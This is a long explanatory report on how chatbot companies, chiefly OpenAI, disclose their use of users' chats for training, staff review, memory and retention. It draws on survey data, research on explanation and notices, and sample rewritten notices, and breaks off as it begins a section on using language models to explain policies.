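Resignation can look like indifference in a survey, since a resigned person may also report little concern and leave every switch alone. It can also look like ignorance, as the 10% who expected training to continue after an opt-out may have misread the switch, or may have understood it and not believed the company. Asking both "What does the company say this switch does?" and "What do you think really happens?" would distinguish these two explanations.

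Clearer wording can correct only the first of those answers. People who give the second want evidence. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), about half of the participants wanted to know who could access their conversations, and one wanted independent proof that the company had deleted them as promised. A writer can't supply that proof, but can avoid confirming the cynics' view by promising no more than the company does.

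### What an explanation has to correct

The list below ranks misunderstandings and gaps in knowledge by how many people seem to have them and how much harm they can do, especially by leading someone to reveal something they can't take back. The first four are based on counts from Malki and colleagues' UK survey. The order of the rest is a judgement, because nobody has counted them well.

1. **"If I delete my chats or opt out, the model forgets them."** About half expected this of deletion and 36% of the opt-out. Someone who believes it may type freely now and plan to clean up later.
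2. **"I can't refuse training."** Some 71% had not known about the opt-out. This is mostly a gap in knowledge, and the easiest item on the list to fix.
3. **"Deleted chats are gone at once."** Three-quarters expected this. Saved memories, separate files and copies kept for review make the error worse.
4. **"Only a machine sees my chats."** Some 60% had never thought about staff reading them, though 91% found it plausible once someone raised it.
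5. **"The chatbot forgets when the chat ends."** This was once true of most products, and now depends on a setting that is usually on. The explanation also has to separate memory from training.
6. **"My chats train only my own chatbot."** People who think this will see training as a personal benefit and miss the risk to their privacy.
7. **"It knows only what I tell it."** People who leave out their name may still give away their job, age or health.
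8. **"Health-privacy law protects what I type."** This matters most in the United States, and for people like the depot worker it may decide whether they mention the medication at all.

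## Writing an explanation of data use

By this stage the writer knows what the company discloses and which mistakes its users make. The writer still has to choose which facts to give, in what order, and how much to leave for readers who ask. Research on explanation helps with those choices, though most of it is about automated decisions, such as refusing someone a loan.

### What people want when they ask

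People tend to ask specific questions. One user had read that OpenAI has ways of keeping personal information out of its training data, and asked in *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, whether that covered passwords, file names and the file locations in error logs. A paragraph about OpenAI's commitment to privacy would not have answered this question.

*Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) builds on a philosophical tradition in which explaining means trying to help another person understand something by answering their questions. On this view, judging an explanation requires knowing who will read it and what they want to know.

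Many questions also imply a contrast. Tim Miller's review of the social-science research, which Sovrano and colleagues cite, argues that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *rather than something else*. Someone who asks "Why does OpenAI train on my chats?" may mean "and not on my employer's?" or "and not when I pay for the service?", which need different answers. On the first, OpenAI states that it doesn't train on business content by default, but it doesn't explain why it treats that content differently.

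*Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2020), by the same three researchers, lists several types of explanation. All of them could come up for the depot worker who asked ChatGPT about sertraline and night shifts.

| Type | A question it answers |
|---|---|
| Descriptive | What does ChatGPT keep from my chat? |
| Causal | Why did it mention my night shifts when I asked about holidays? |
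| Justificatory | What entitles the company to train on my chats? |
| Contrastive | What would be different if I turned training off? |

Privacy policies mostly answer the descriptive and justificatory questions, because the law requires it. But users need an answer to the contrastive question before they can decide whether to change a setting.

Readers also differ in how much they want to know. One participant in Haque and colleagues' focus groups said, "I should be able to decide how much information is provided to me." *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025) describes similar differences among 22 people who tried a tool that rates privacy policies. Some already knew the subject and wanted specific, extensive explanations. Some knew little but explored patiently and discovered their questions as they went. Others wanted only a quick summary.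 The study is too small to show how common each group is, but a single text of fixed length would have disappointed some of the participants.

### Explainable and explained

Sovrano and colleagues argue that many explanations are poor because people confuse making something explainable with explaining it. Something is explainable when the facts needed to explain it exist in a usable form. Explaining it means selecting and arranging those facts for a particular person with a particular purpose. OpenAI's use of chats is largely explainable, since its help articles contain most of the facts, but a user who would have to combine six of those articles to get an answer has not received an explanation.

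Sovrano and colleagues compare the problem to a security camera outside a bank. The camera records hundreds of hours of excellent video, but an investigator needs only the three seconds in which a suspect walks past. Nobody could have picked out those seconds in advance, because their importance depends on the investigation. Similarly, a single text for all readers either omits facts that some of them need or, if it is complete, makes each reader search through material meant for others.

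Their solution is to let readers choose a path. They call the set of explanations a reader could reach an "explanatory space", and describe each step through it with a function:

p(D, Eₜ, iₜ) = Eₜ₊₁

D is everything there is to explain, Eₜ is what the reader has seen after t steps, and iₜ is what the reader does next. The process p uses all three to produce the next version of the explanation. Suppose E₀ is "OpenAI may train on your chats unless you turn this off." The depot worker selects "What about chats I've already sent?", which is i₀. E₁ adds that the opt-out covers only new chats. Another reader might select "Who can read them?" and get a different explanation from the same facts.

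Sovrano and colleagues suggest putting simple information before complex, general before specific, and relevant before marginal. They also want each explanation to be sourced, adaptable, grounded and expandable. An explanation of data use could do this by linking each claim to the policy, adapting to the reader's purpose, pointing to the reader's own stored data, and letting the reader expand any unfamiliar term.

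The researchers leave the choice of path to the reader. They argue that software making this choice would itself be making automated decisions that someone would have to explain.

Clickable text isn't enough, as they acknowledge and their own mock-up illustrates. In it, an Italian father, Giulio, asks a system to remove his 14-year-old son's WhatsApp profile. The system refuses because Italian law lets 14-year-olds consent for themselves. Giulio can open or close every part of the explanation, but it begins by describing the dataset as "an HTTP request/response pair". One of the rules it displays also lets children under 14 in Italy consent, the reverse of the law. A single correct sentence saying that his son is old enough to consent would have helped Giulio more.

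### Where the model fits data use

The model suits data use because there are many separate facts and each reader needs only a few. But the researchers designed it for automated decisions, which differ from data use in ways that affect how to write the explanation.

A customer who is refused a contract has a reason to ask about it, but someone whose chat goes into a training run notices nothing. Most people in Malki and colleagues' survey had never thought about staff reading their chats, so many users wouldn't think to ask who reads them. A visible list of questions helps in a way that an empty search box doesn't, because seeing "Who can read my chats?" makes users aware that someone might. Even with a list, many people will stop at the opening text, so the writer has to put the surprising facts there.

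An explanation of data use also needs to come earlier than an explanation of a decision. Someone can contest a credit decision after receiving an explanation, and the decision may change. Once a company has trained a model on a person's chat, an explanation comes too late for that person to prevent the training.

The model also depends on the facts being available. Sovrano and colleagues state that they assume a system that can be explained. But a company may not have published a fact about its data use, or may not yet have decided what it will do with the data. In either case, the reader cannot find the answer by any path through the documents.

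### A checklist for each use of data

In *From procedures to peril*, Ebert, Fischer-Hübner and colleagues (2026) argue that the main fault of privacy notices is that they describe what companies do with data but not what could happen as a result. Working that out takes expertise that most people lack. Medicine leaflets, by contrast, list side effects, so patients don't have to deduce them from the drug's chemistry.

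The checklist below therefore covers consequences as well as practices.

| Item | What the reader should learn |
|---|---|
| What is taken | Whether it includes files, images, voice and the chatbot's replies |
| What the company does with it | An action, such as storing, reading, training or sending |
| Why | The purpose, and who benefits |
| Who sees it | Staff, contractors, other companies or only software |
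| For how long | When the period starts, and what can extend it |
| What follows for the user | A concrete result, good or bad |
| What the user can change | The steps, and what they cover |
| What cannot be undone | The point after which a choice comes too late |
| What is uncertain | What the company doesn't say, hasn't decided or can't predict |

The writer should explain each use of data separately. A chat, a saved memory and a training copy can each be kept for a different length of time, so a single answer about how long "your data" is kept would be wrong for at least one of them.

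The consequences are usually the hardest part to fill in. A writer inside the company may find them in its data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that European law requires for high-risk projects. Ebert and colleagues point out that the company doesn't have to show this analysis to its users.

### What a training clause leaves open

In its US privacy policy of September 2026, OpenAI writes that it "may use Content you provide us to improve our Services", for instance by training ChatGPT's models, and links to instructions for opting out. The sentence gives a purpose and one example of a use, so the writer has to look elsewhere to complete the checklist.

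The right-hand column lists facts missing from the policy and from OpenAI's help articles on consumer services, model improvement and retention.

| Item | What OpenAI discloses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What is taken | Prompts, replies, files, images, audio, video and data from connected services | Which chats it selects for training |
| What it does | Trains models, after "steps" to reduce personal information | What those steps remove, and what "improve" covers besides training |
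| Why | To make models more accurate, capable and safe | Why personal accounts have a different default from business accounts |
| Who sees it | Authorised staff and contractors, for four stated reasons | How many chats they read |
| For how long | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | How long it keeps de-identified copies |
| What follows | Better models | How likely a model is to repeat a personal detail |
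| What the user can change | The training setting, or a temporary chat | Why a rated reply overrides the setting |
| What cannot be undone | The opt-out covers new chats only | What deleting a chat means for models already trained on it |
| What is uncertain | The word "may" | Whether that means some chats, some users or a right it hasn't used |

Some of these gaps matter little to most users, but what OpenAI removes before training matters a great deal to someone with a medical letter.

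### A version for a new user

In the three versions below, italics mark statements that those OpenAI documents don't supply.

> OpenAI may use your chats, including files and images, to train future AI models. You're included unless you open Settings, then Data controls, and turn off "Improve the model for everyone". That covers new chats only, and voice has its own switch. If you rate a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on that whole chat. *Deleting a chat later won't remove what a model has already learned from it.* Staff and contractors can read some chats even when training is off, for example to investigate abuse. *OpenAI doesn't say how many they read, or which personal details it removes before training.*

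This is 107 words and takes about 27 seconds to read. It includes the statement about deletion, which follows from how training works, because about half the people in the UK survey believed the opposite. The first "may" is necessary because OpenAI doesn't disclose which chats it selects.

The new user doesn't need the legal basis or the transfer safeguards, which can stay in the full policy, one link away.

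### A version for someone about to upload a medical file

Suppose the depot worker wants ChatGPT to explain a letter from the doctor. The general facts about data use are the same, but the worker is now deciding whether to upload this letter.

> Before you upload this file, check that training is off: open Settings, then Data controls, and look for "Improve the model for everyone". If it's on, OpenAI may train on the file. *You can't remove it from a model afterwards.* With training off, avoid rating the replies, because a rating may let OpenAI train on the whole chat. Staff or contractors may still read the file for security, support or legal reasons. ChatGPT may save it separately, so deleting the chat may not delete the file. If memory is on, ChatGPT may also remember facts from the chat. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law that binds your doctor, doesn't cover the copy you give ChatGPT.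 Upload only the pages you need, and cover your name and patient number. *OpenAI doesn't say whether it removes diagnoses before training.*

The instruction comes first because the reader can still act on it. OpenAI tells people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review or use, but that advice appears near the end of a long help article.

The statement about HIPAA needs to distinguish between OpenAI's copy of a medical record and the hospital's. *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, quotes EPIC lawyer Sara Geoghegan's warning that sharing records with ChatGPT "would remove the HIPAA protection from those records". This is right about OpenAI's copy, but the hospital's stays protected. It would also be wrong to tell readers that no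 health-privacy law applies, since OpenAI acknowledges that laws in Washington state and Nevada may cover some of the information people give its Health feature.

That feature needs its own version, because it lets US users connect hospital records directly and OpenAI has changed the terms. At launch, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on Health conversations. In early November 2026, OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* still ruled out training on connected records and on conversations that used them, whatever the user's training setting. On 19 November, OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* still ruled out training on the synced records but allowed it on conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's settings. A diagnosis that ChatGPT quotes from a record could therefore be used in training as part of the conversation.

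A writer who had copied the help article would have been giving users the wrong answer two weeks later. When two documents conflict like this, the explanation should follow the one that is newer and permits more data use, and the writer should ask the company to correct the other.

Health information is also less separate from ordinary chats than it used to be. According to OpenAI's earlier help article, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, it never flowed back into a user's main chats. ChatGPT can now use connected records anywhere in the product if the user's permissions allow it, and conversations about those records can create ordinary memories.

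### A version for someone deleting an account

This reader wants to know what will be gone. The mistake to prevent is believing that everything will be.

> Your chats disappear from your account at once, and OpenAI schedules them for deletion from its systems within 30 days. It may keep some information longer for security or legal reasons, as well as payment records and a record of your deletion request. If you allowed training, OpenAI may already have detached some chats from your account. It doesn't delete those, *and they may still contain names or other details you typed. OpenAI doesn't say how long it keeps them. Models that have already trained on your chats won't change.* You'll also lose access to OpenAI's API, its service for software developers, and have to wait 30 days to open a new account with the same email address. You can save anything you need before you continue.

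The passage about detached chats comes from an easily missed condition in OpenAI's policy, which links this exception to the user's permission for training. A setting left on for two years can therefore affect what happens when the user leaves.

Calling these chats "anonymous" would be shorter but might be false, because OpenAI doesn't list what it removes from the text.

These three versions depend on what the person is doing, not on who they are. Freiberger and colleagues warn that tailoring explanations to individuals can require them to reveal more about themselves. The product can already detect when someone selects a file or opens the account-deletion screen, so it can show a suitable explanation without a profile of the reader.

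### How rewriting goes wrong

A reassuring tone can hide the choice to opt out from readers. OpenAI begins its article on model improvement by calling the ability to improve "one of the most useful and promising features of AI models". It mentions the opt-out at the end of the fourth sentence, after telling users that sharing content helps its models become "better at solving your specific problems". That claim may well be true, but it could also strengthen the mistaken belief that a person's chats train only their own chatbot. Mentioning encryption can be reassuring in a similar way, because encryption protects chats from outsiders, but readers worried about staff access or training would learn nothing from it.

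Frightening people isn't a good alternative. Ebert and colleagues cite a review in which 11 of 13 studies of privacy warnings found positive effects. But many studies in this field took place in laboratories, and warnings can provoke resistance or resignation. The researchers recommend pairing a warning with something people can do about the risk. The medical version does this with "check that training is off" and "cover your name."

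Summaries often leave out exceptions. In its summary of the July 2026 policy, Anthropic tells users that "you can control whether your conversations are used" to improve its models. The previous policy, preserved by ConductAtlas, listed two cases in which opting out would not prevent this use: chats flagged for safety review, and material that users report, for example through the feedback buttons. Anthropic's help pages still describe an exception for flagged chats. A user who relied on the summary could send feedback without knowing that doing so may allow Anthropic to use the chat this way, or that Anthropic keeps feedback for five years.

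An exception belongs in the opening text if missing it would lead readers to do something they were trying to avoid. The rule on rated replies belongs there because someone who has opted out could undo that choice for a chat by clicking once to rate a reply.

Numbers sound clear, but they can make an explanation falsely precise. "OpenAI deletes your chats in 30 days" is easier to read than a sentence with exceptions, but it is wrong for some chats. Replacing OpenAI's promise of "steps to reduce" personal information with "OpenAI removes personal information" would also promise much more than OpenAI does. Probabilities are even riskier. Ebert and colleagues imagine telling users that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of their location data becoming public within a year, but note that the data needed for such an estimate hardly exist.

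One proposal is to state the uncertainty in the explanation. A dating app that shares location data with 200 partners could say that it is uncertain what will happen to the data afterwards, which tells people more than the number of partners alone. For a chatbot, the writer first has to find out what kind of uncertainty the word "may" covers in the privacy policy.

| What "may" means | A clearer sentence |
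|---|---|
| It happens unless the user acts | "We do this unless you turn it off." |
| It happens to some chats | "Staff read some chats. We don't publish how many." |
| The company hasn't decided | "We don't do this now. We'll tell you before we start." |
| Nobody can predict it | "A model could repeat something you typed. We can't say how likely that is." |

Too much detail causes problems even when it is accurate. Ebert and colleagues cite research in which people quickly learned to ignore frequent or irrelevant warnings, so they advise choosing the risks that are most severe and most relevant to the audience. Vague explanations are also a problem. Participants in the study by Freiberger and colleagues complained that explanations were too generic and sounded much the same for good and bad policies. A writer can check for this by replacing the company's name with a competitor's and cutting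 any sentence that still works, such as "We take your privacy seriously and use your data responsibly".

### Whether simple wording misleads

A serious objection to this rewriting is that language models are complicated and ordinary words describe them badly. The new user's version says that a model has "learned" from a chat, which could suggest that it stores the chat and can look it up. "Delete", "remember" and "forget" have similar problems. A friendly summary may leave readers confident in a mistaken understanding, while readers who give up on a dense policy at least know that they haven't understood it.

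Sovrano and colleagues give this objection some theoretical support. They argue that a short explanation of a complex subject can't contain everything every reader needs, though they don't test this claim on readers in that paper. Ebert and colleagues cite more direct evidence from privacy research. In one study, half the participants misinterpreted descriptions of data practices, and in others people often misread icons meant to simplify them. Some researchers call such simplifications "privacy empowerment illusions". These findings count against some ways of simplifying, but participants may have misread the descriptions as much because they were difficult as because they were simplified.

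A simple sentence can be accurate if it claims less. For example, an explanation can say "Deleting a chat removes it from your account" instead of "Deleting a chat removes it from OpenAI", which is false. It can then describe what happens on the company's servers and link to the exceptions. For readers who might misunderstand "learned", it can add, "Training changes the numbers inside the model. It doesn't save your chat as a file there, but the model may sometimes repeat parts of its training text." This corrects the beliefs that the model keeps everything and that it keeps nothing, without requiring any mathematics.

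A layered explanation is accurate only if each layer is true on its own. A summary that says "You control your data" is still misleading if the exceptions are three links away, because many readers will never reach them. Readers who want only a quick overview rely on the summary most. The writer therefore has to include in the first layer any exception that would reverse the answer a reader takes from it, even if this makes the layer longer.

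An outside writer can honestly say "OpenAI doesn't say how many chats staff read" if they have no way to find out. But if OpenAI left the same gap in its own explanation, users could fairly ask why it didn't give the number. A writer inside the company should ask the team most likely to know each missing fact, and publish "we don't know" only when that team doesn't know either.

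## Choosing the format and the moment

A writer with a good explanation still has to decide where and when people will see it. People have different questions when they sign up for a chatbot, when they upload a doctor's letter, and when they find an old fact in a chat about holidays months later. A page that answers all these questions at sign-up will mostly go unread. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a literature review, cites many laboratory and field studies in which users routinely ignored notices.

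### Timing, place, medium and response

*A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* (Schaub, Balebako and colleagues, 2015) divides the design of a notice into four choices: when it appears (timing), where it appears (channel), what medium it uses (modality) and whether the user has to respond (control). The table follows the definitions in a summary by UFSC, a Brazilian university, with examples for a chatbot.

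| Choice | Option | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | At setup | A screen during sign-up |
| | Just in time | A message when the user selects a file |
| | Context-dependent | A warning when a chat turns to health |
| | Periodic | A yearly reminder of what memory contains |
| | Persistent | A symbol that stays visible while memory is on |
| | On demand | A link for people who want to know more |
| Channel | Primary | The chat window |
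| | Secondary | An email |
| | Public | A sign in a waiting room where an AI system transcribes conversations |
| Modality | Visual | Text, a picture or an animation |
| | Auditory | A spoken sentence in voice mode |
| | Haptic | A vibration when the microphone turns on |
| | Machine-readable | A file that a browser can compare with the user's preferences |
| Control | Blocking | The user has to choose before continuing |
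| | Non-blocking | The user can ignore the choice |
| | Decoupled | The choice is on a website, outside the chatbot |

Each choice limits the others. A vibration can signal that something has happened but not what, and few people would listen to a table of data types read aloud in voice mode. A warning that appears when a chat turns to health requires software to detect the topic, which is itself a use of the data.

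Most of these options leave room for only a sentence or two. *User-centric privacy* (Schaub, 2019) advises designers to emphasise practices that people don't expect. It cites a study of a fitness tracker in which 94% of people expected it to collect their steps but only 31% expected it to collect their location. A one-line notice for that device should mention location. For a chatbot, the notice could say that deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has learned from it, since about half the people in Malki and colleagues' UK survey believed the opposite.

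The notice also needs a control beside it. *A Design Space for Privacy Choices* (Feng, Yao and Sadeh, 2021) cites research in which people felt their privacy was more violated when they learned about a practice but could do nothing about it. The paper also recommends presenting the choice neutrally, which would rule out a bright "Help improve the model" button above a faint link for refusing.

### A link, a separate screen or a line beside the feature

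Companies usually put privacy information behind a link that hardly anyone opens. For *Bolder is Better*, Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler (2021) asked members of a German online panel to try a fictitious fitness app and comment on its usability. The researchers were really studying the app's privacy notice, which was about 55 words long. They analysed the answers of 2,274 people.

Some participants saw only a link to the notice. Others saw the notice on its own screen, or saw its four parts separately, each at the bottom of a screen that introduced the relevant feature. A control group saw no notice. Some notices described benign practices, such as keeping encrypted location data on the phone, while others described intrusive ones, such as sending voice recordings to Russia and never deleting them. Afterwards, everyone answered eight multiple-choice questions about what the app did with their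 data.

| Where the notice was | Correct answers beyond guessing, out of 8 | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a link | 0.09 | Almost none |
| Beside each feature | 1.10 | 2 to 3 seconds |
| On its own screen | 2.24 | 8 to 11 seconds |

Only 16 of the 652 people who saw the link clicked on it (2.5%).

The researchers had expected people to remember most when the information was beside the feature it concerned. They concluded that people may need some disruption to notice privacy information at all. This is weaker evidence against just-in-time notices than it seems, because the app wasn't collecting anything when the lines appeared, and each was easy to skip on the way to the "Next" button. A message that opens when someone selects a medical file can be relevant and hard to miss.

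Even a dedicated screen has limited effect. People who saw the intrusive notice on one got only about four of the eight questions right a few minutes after reading it.

The control group's guesses show that a notice is most useful when an app's practices are more intrusive than people expect. Their guesses matched the benign practices on an average of 2.80 questions out of eight, but the intrusive ones on only 1.35. People had assumed that the app would treat their data well, and those who read about intrusive practices remembered them better.

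The intrusive notice also lowered trust in the app when it appeared on its own screen, by 1.33 points on a six-point scale compared with the control group. Notices behind a link had no detectable effect on trust. A company that has to disclose an unwelcome practice therefore has a commercial reason to put the notice behind a link.

### Layered and just-in-time notices

Layered notices let a company put a short summary in front of its full legal text, but readers may stop at the summary even if it doesn't answer their question.

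McDonald, Reeder and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, compared policy formats using 749 internet users and the policies of six companies. People answered questions faster with layered policies than with ordinary text, but less accurately, probably because they answered from the summary without opening the full policy. Users could not reliably understand the companies' practices in any format, and they disliked all the formats about equally. Policies with better readability scores didn't produce better answers either.

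A just-in-time notice appears when the company is about to collect or use data. It can include only what is relevant to what the user is doing, and the user can still change their mind. But it interrupts people who are trying to do something else, and they learn to dismiss it if it appears too often. The best moment to show it is also uncertain. Elbitar (2021) noted that there was too little evidence to support the common advice on when phone apps should ask for permissions.

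Meta's *Privacy Transparency White Paper* lists layered and just-in-time notices among practices many companies have already adopted. The formats below, apart from app store labels, have mostly been used only in research.

### Icons and comics

An icon is quick to see, fits on a phone and needs no translation, but it only helps people who know what it means. *A Scoping Review and Guidelines on Privacy Policy's Visualization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of icons for California's right to stop a company selling personal information. The icons needed specific words beside them to convey that right accurately. Icons work better for a state people already understand, such as a microphone being on, than for a message like "we may train future models on this chat", which has no obvious picture.

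Comics show data practices through characters and events. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (Méndez and Such, 2026) describes earlier research on them as mixed. Some studies found that comics made people more engaged, while others found no gain in comprehension or even a loss. Comics can make people more cautious when used in permission requests, and they have done better in teaching children about privacy. They would be expensive to maintain for a chatbot because someone has to redraw them whenever the terms change.

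### Nutrition labels and app stores

A privacy nutrition label is a standard table, typically with types of data in the rows and uses or recipients in the columns. Every company uses the same layout, so people can learn it once and then compare products.

*A "nutrition label" for privacy* (Kelley, Bresee and colleagues, 2009) tested a privacy label in a laboratory with 24 people, who found information faster and more accurately than in ordinary policies and enjoyed the task more. In a larger online study, *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), the same Carnegie Mellon group gave each of 789 people the label, one of two shorter versions, a full policy or a layered one. The group concluded that the standard table was best, according to *Better Formats for Privacy Notices* (Crompton, 2010).

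The label's inventors ran these studies on website policies written long before chatbots, and asked people to look up specific facts, the task a table suits best. A table is worse at conveying conditions and consequences. On a label for ChatGPT, the cell for training on chats could read "yes, unless you opt out", but it would have no room for the exception for rated replies, or to explain that data is hard to remove from a trained model.

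Apple put privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020, and Google added a similar "Data safety" section to Google Play in 2022. People can read these before they install an app, which is early enough to choose another one. But developers fill in the labels themselves. In *See No Evil* (2023), the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular Google Play apps with the apps' privacy policies and reported discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. Google objected that a company's policy may cover many products while a label covers only one app, which could explain some of the discrepancies. Mozilla also couldn't determine which document was wrong without observing what data the app sends.

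Some errors are probably unintentional. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which developers lacked the expertise to write clear policies, or could not verify what the outside code in their apps did with data. But websites also deliberately misused an older standard, P3P (the Platform for Privacy Preferences), which let them publish their privacy practices in a form that browsers could read. By 2010 most sites ignored or abused it, according to Crompton. Internet Explorer accepted P3P policies with bogus or missing entries.

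An auditor should therefore also compare a chatbot's app-store label with its privacy policy. Users can't assume that the store has checked the label.

### Five formats for two policies

Méndez and Such ran one of the few direct comparisons that include a chatbot company's policy. They tested "scrollytelling", an animated narrative that advances as the reader scrolls. The full policy stays on the left of the screen, while an animation on the right shows where the data come from, which data the company collects and who receives them. When a step concerns a particular clause, the policy scrolls to that clause and highlights it. The narrative ends in an interactive chart, where solid blocks mark data that the company definitely collects or shares and striped blocks mark conditional statements such as "we may".

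The animation leaves out how the company processes data and how people can use their rights, so a reader who wants to know about training or deletion still has to search the text. It also takes a lot of work to make. The researchers tried to extract the data flows automatically, but the software treated a heading such as "Information you provide" as a single item and missed the names, emails and phone numbers listed under it, so they coded both policies by hand.

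They recruited 600 UK adults through Prolific and analysed the answers of 454. Most of the others had failed attention checks or seemed to be answering at random. Each participant saw one policy in one format. The policies were OpenAI's European policy of February 2024, at about 2,900 words, and TikTok's of November 2023, at about 6,500. The formats were:

- the ordinary text;
- the animated narrative;
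- a nutrition label that showed extracts from the policy when the reader pointed at a cell;
- the same label with a link to the full policy;
- the narrative's final chart, without the animation before it.

Participants had to spend at least 90 seconds with the policy. They then marked eight statements true or false, with the policy still available. Four statements were about facts given in the text, such as whether the company collects location data. The other four required interpretation, such as whether law enforcement can access all of a user's data. Finally, participants rated the experience on scales from 1 to 5.

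| Format | Accuracy (model estimate) | Accuracy (raw average) | Time to answer | Engagement | Mental effort | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 73.6% | 75% | 245 s | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Animated narrative | 75.5% | 72% | 239 s | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Label | 78.1% | 76% | 279 s | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Label with link | 75.6% | 72% | 281 s | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Chart alone | 72.7% | 71% | 328 s | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

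The raw column averages the observed results for the two policies, weighted equally. The narrative scored slightly higher than plain text in the model estimates but lower in the raw results. In the paper's own regression, the odds of a correct answer were also higher with text, at 1.19 times the odds with the narrative (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.44). So there is no good evidence that the narrative improved comprehension. The label did slightly better than the narrative, with an odds ratio of 1.27 (1.04 to 1.56).

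The experience ratings differed much more clearly. People found the narrative more engaging, clearer and less tiring than the text, and were more willing to use it again. But the labels and the chart scored about as well, so the benefit may come from replacing a long block of text rather than from telling a story. Some participants complained about having to point at each cell of the label, and one said it "felt like it was trying to hide things".

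No format clearly changed participants' trust in the company. But of the 231 who had been unsure how much data the company collected, 167 said after seeing the policy that it collected too much, and 49 said the amount was about right.

### Why the scores say little about ordinary use

Someone who knows nothing can expect to get half of a set of true/false questions right. If people either know an answer or toss a coin, then

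share known = 2 × accuracy − 1

By this rough correction, a score of 75.5% means people knew about 51% of the answers. The correction doesn't account for people who are confidently wrong, but it shows why scores in the seventies are less impressive than they look.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. Participants had to look at a policy for 90 seconds and were paid to answer questions about it. They could also search the policy while answering, so the test measured how well they could look things up, not what they would remember when typing a message a week later. Of those who had the label with a link, 90% opened the full policy, compared with 2.5% who opened the notice in Ebert and colleagues' fitness app, where no one had mentioned privacy. A format that makes people more willing to read might help more in ordinary use than this test could show, but Méndez and Such didn't measure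 whether anyone would start reading unprompted.

The policy affected participants' scores far more than the format did. Participants got about 60% right for OpenAI and 87% for TikTok, a gap of 27 points, while the raw averages for the five formats were within 5 points of each other. Corrected for guessing, these scores fall to about 20% for OpenAI and 74% for TikTok.

Méndez and Such suggest that the clarity of a policy may limit how much any format can help. This is plausible, but their experiment can't establish it. The eight statements had the same wording for both companies, but a statement could be true of one and false of the other, so one set of answers may have been easier. TikTok also has a reputation for collecting data, so a suspicious person who marked every statement about data collection as true might have scored well without reading anything. A control group like the one in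 the fitness-app experiment, which answered the questions without seeing a policy, would have shown how much people could guess.

The comparison is at least evidence against judging a policy by its length, since people scored higher on the policy that was more than twice as long.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on presenting privacy policies and concluded that comprehension remains low and that companies rarely adopt the designs. They didn't pool the results, so the review can't show which format works best. Consistent with the evidence above, they describe a dilemma between games and other engaging formats, which are hard to use at scale, and standard labels, which are practical but don't overcome people's apathy. They favour short interventions at the moment of a decision, adapted to the risk.

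### What a chatbot should show, and when

The suggestions below are extrapolated from research on websites and a fitness app, so a company would need to test them with its own users. They rely on a few short messages, shown while the user can still act. Longer explanations stay one link away, and users can also ask the chatbot about them.

**At sign-up**, the most important choice deserves its own screen. For ChatGPT, it might read:

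> OpenAI may train its AI models on your chats and files. You can turn this off now or later, but that won't undo training that has already happened. Staff can read some chats even when training is off.

This is 39 words, shorter than the notices in the fitness-app experiment. Two buttons of the same size and colour, "Leave training on" and "Turn training off", appear below it, and the user has to press one to continue. Blocking the user is reasonable here because it happens once and concerns something the user can't fully undo. The screen doesn't mention memory, because a new user has no memories yet and would have to remember the explanation until it mattered.

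It also omits the exception for rated replies. That would be a serious omission if the product never mentioned it again, but it can do so when someone who has turned training off clicks on a thumbs-down:

> If you send this rating, OpenAI may train on this whole chat, even though training is off.

**At the first file upload**, the message should appear before the product sends the file. The product knows whether training is on, so it can show one of two messages instead of asking the user to check:

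> Training is on, so OpenAI may train on this file. You can turn training off first.

> Training is off. Staff may still read this file for security, support or legal reasons, and deleting the chat may not delete it.

The first message needs a button that lets people change the setting without losing the file. After the first upload, a small link beside the upload button is enough for most people. Someone who uploads ten files a day would soon stop reading a message that appeared every time. The full message should return, however, if the setting or the terms change.

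**When memory saves something**, the user needs to see the saved fact. "Memory updated" wouldn't reveal whether the chatbot had saved a favourite colour or a prescription. For the depot worker, the message could be:

> Saved for later chats: "takes sertraline, works nights". Deleting this chat may not delete this memory.

An "Undo" button beside the message lets the worker remove the memory at once. The message shouldn't block the conversation, because a chatbot may save many harmless facts. For health and other sensitive subjects, the product could ask before saving. In voice mode, the product shouldn't read the fact aloud, since a colleague might hear it; a short sound and a written message would be safer.

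Users also need to know when the chatbot uses a memory, which may be months after it saved it. The reply could include a small "from memory" mark that users click to see the saved fact and a button to delete it. The mark would also help people who think the chatbot forgets everything between chats.

**When terms change**, users need to see the difference between the old terms and the new ones. A link to a revised policy leaves them to find it themselves. OpenAI's change to its health feature in November 2026 would have made a good test. A message to someone with connected records could have read:

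> Until now, we haven't trained on conversations that use your connected health records. From [date], we may do so if your training setting is on, which it currently is. We still won't train on the records themselves.

The message should also state whether the change covers old conversations and what happens if the user does nothing. A company that wants to use data in a new way should email the message as well as show it in the product, because some people with years of stored chats may not open the chatbot before the change takes effect. Minor corrections can go in a public list of changes, so that people don't learn to dismiss important messages.

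## Using language models to explain privacy policies

Short messages can't cover everything people want to know. The depot worker might ask whether an employer could obtain the chat about sertraline, or whether a rule for Europe applies to them. A language model can search the policy and answer in ordinary words. It can also give wrong answers that are just as fluent, and people who ask a chatbot to avoid reading the policy are unlikely to catch the mistake.

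### From a question to an answer

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, the look-up method behind ChatGPT's memory. With a privacy policy, it has six steps:

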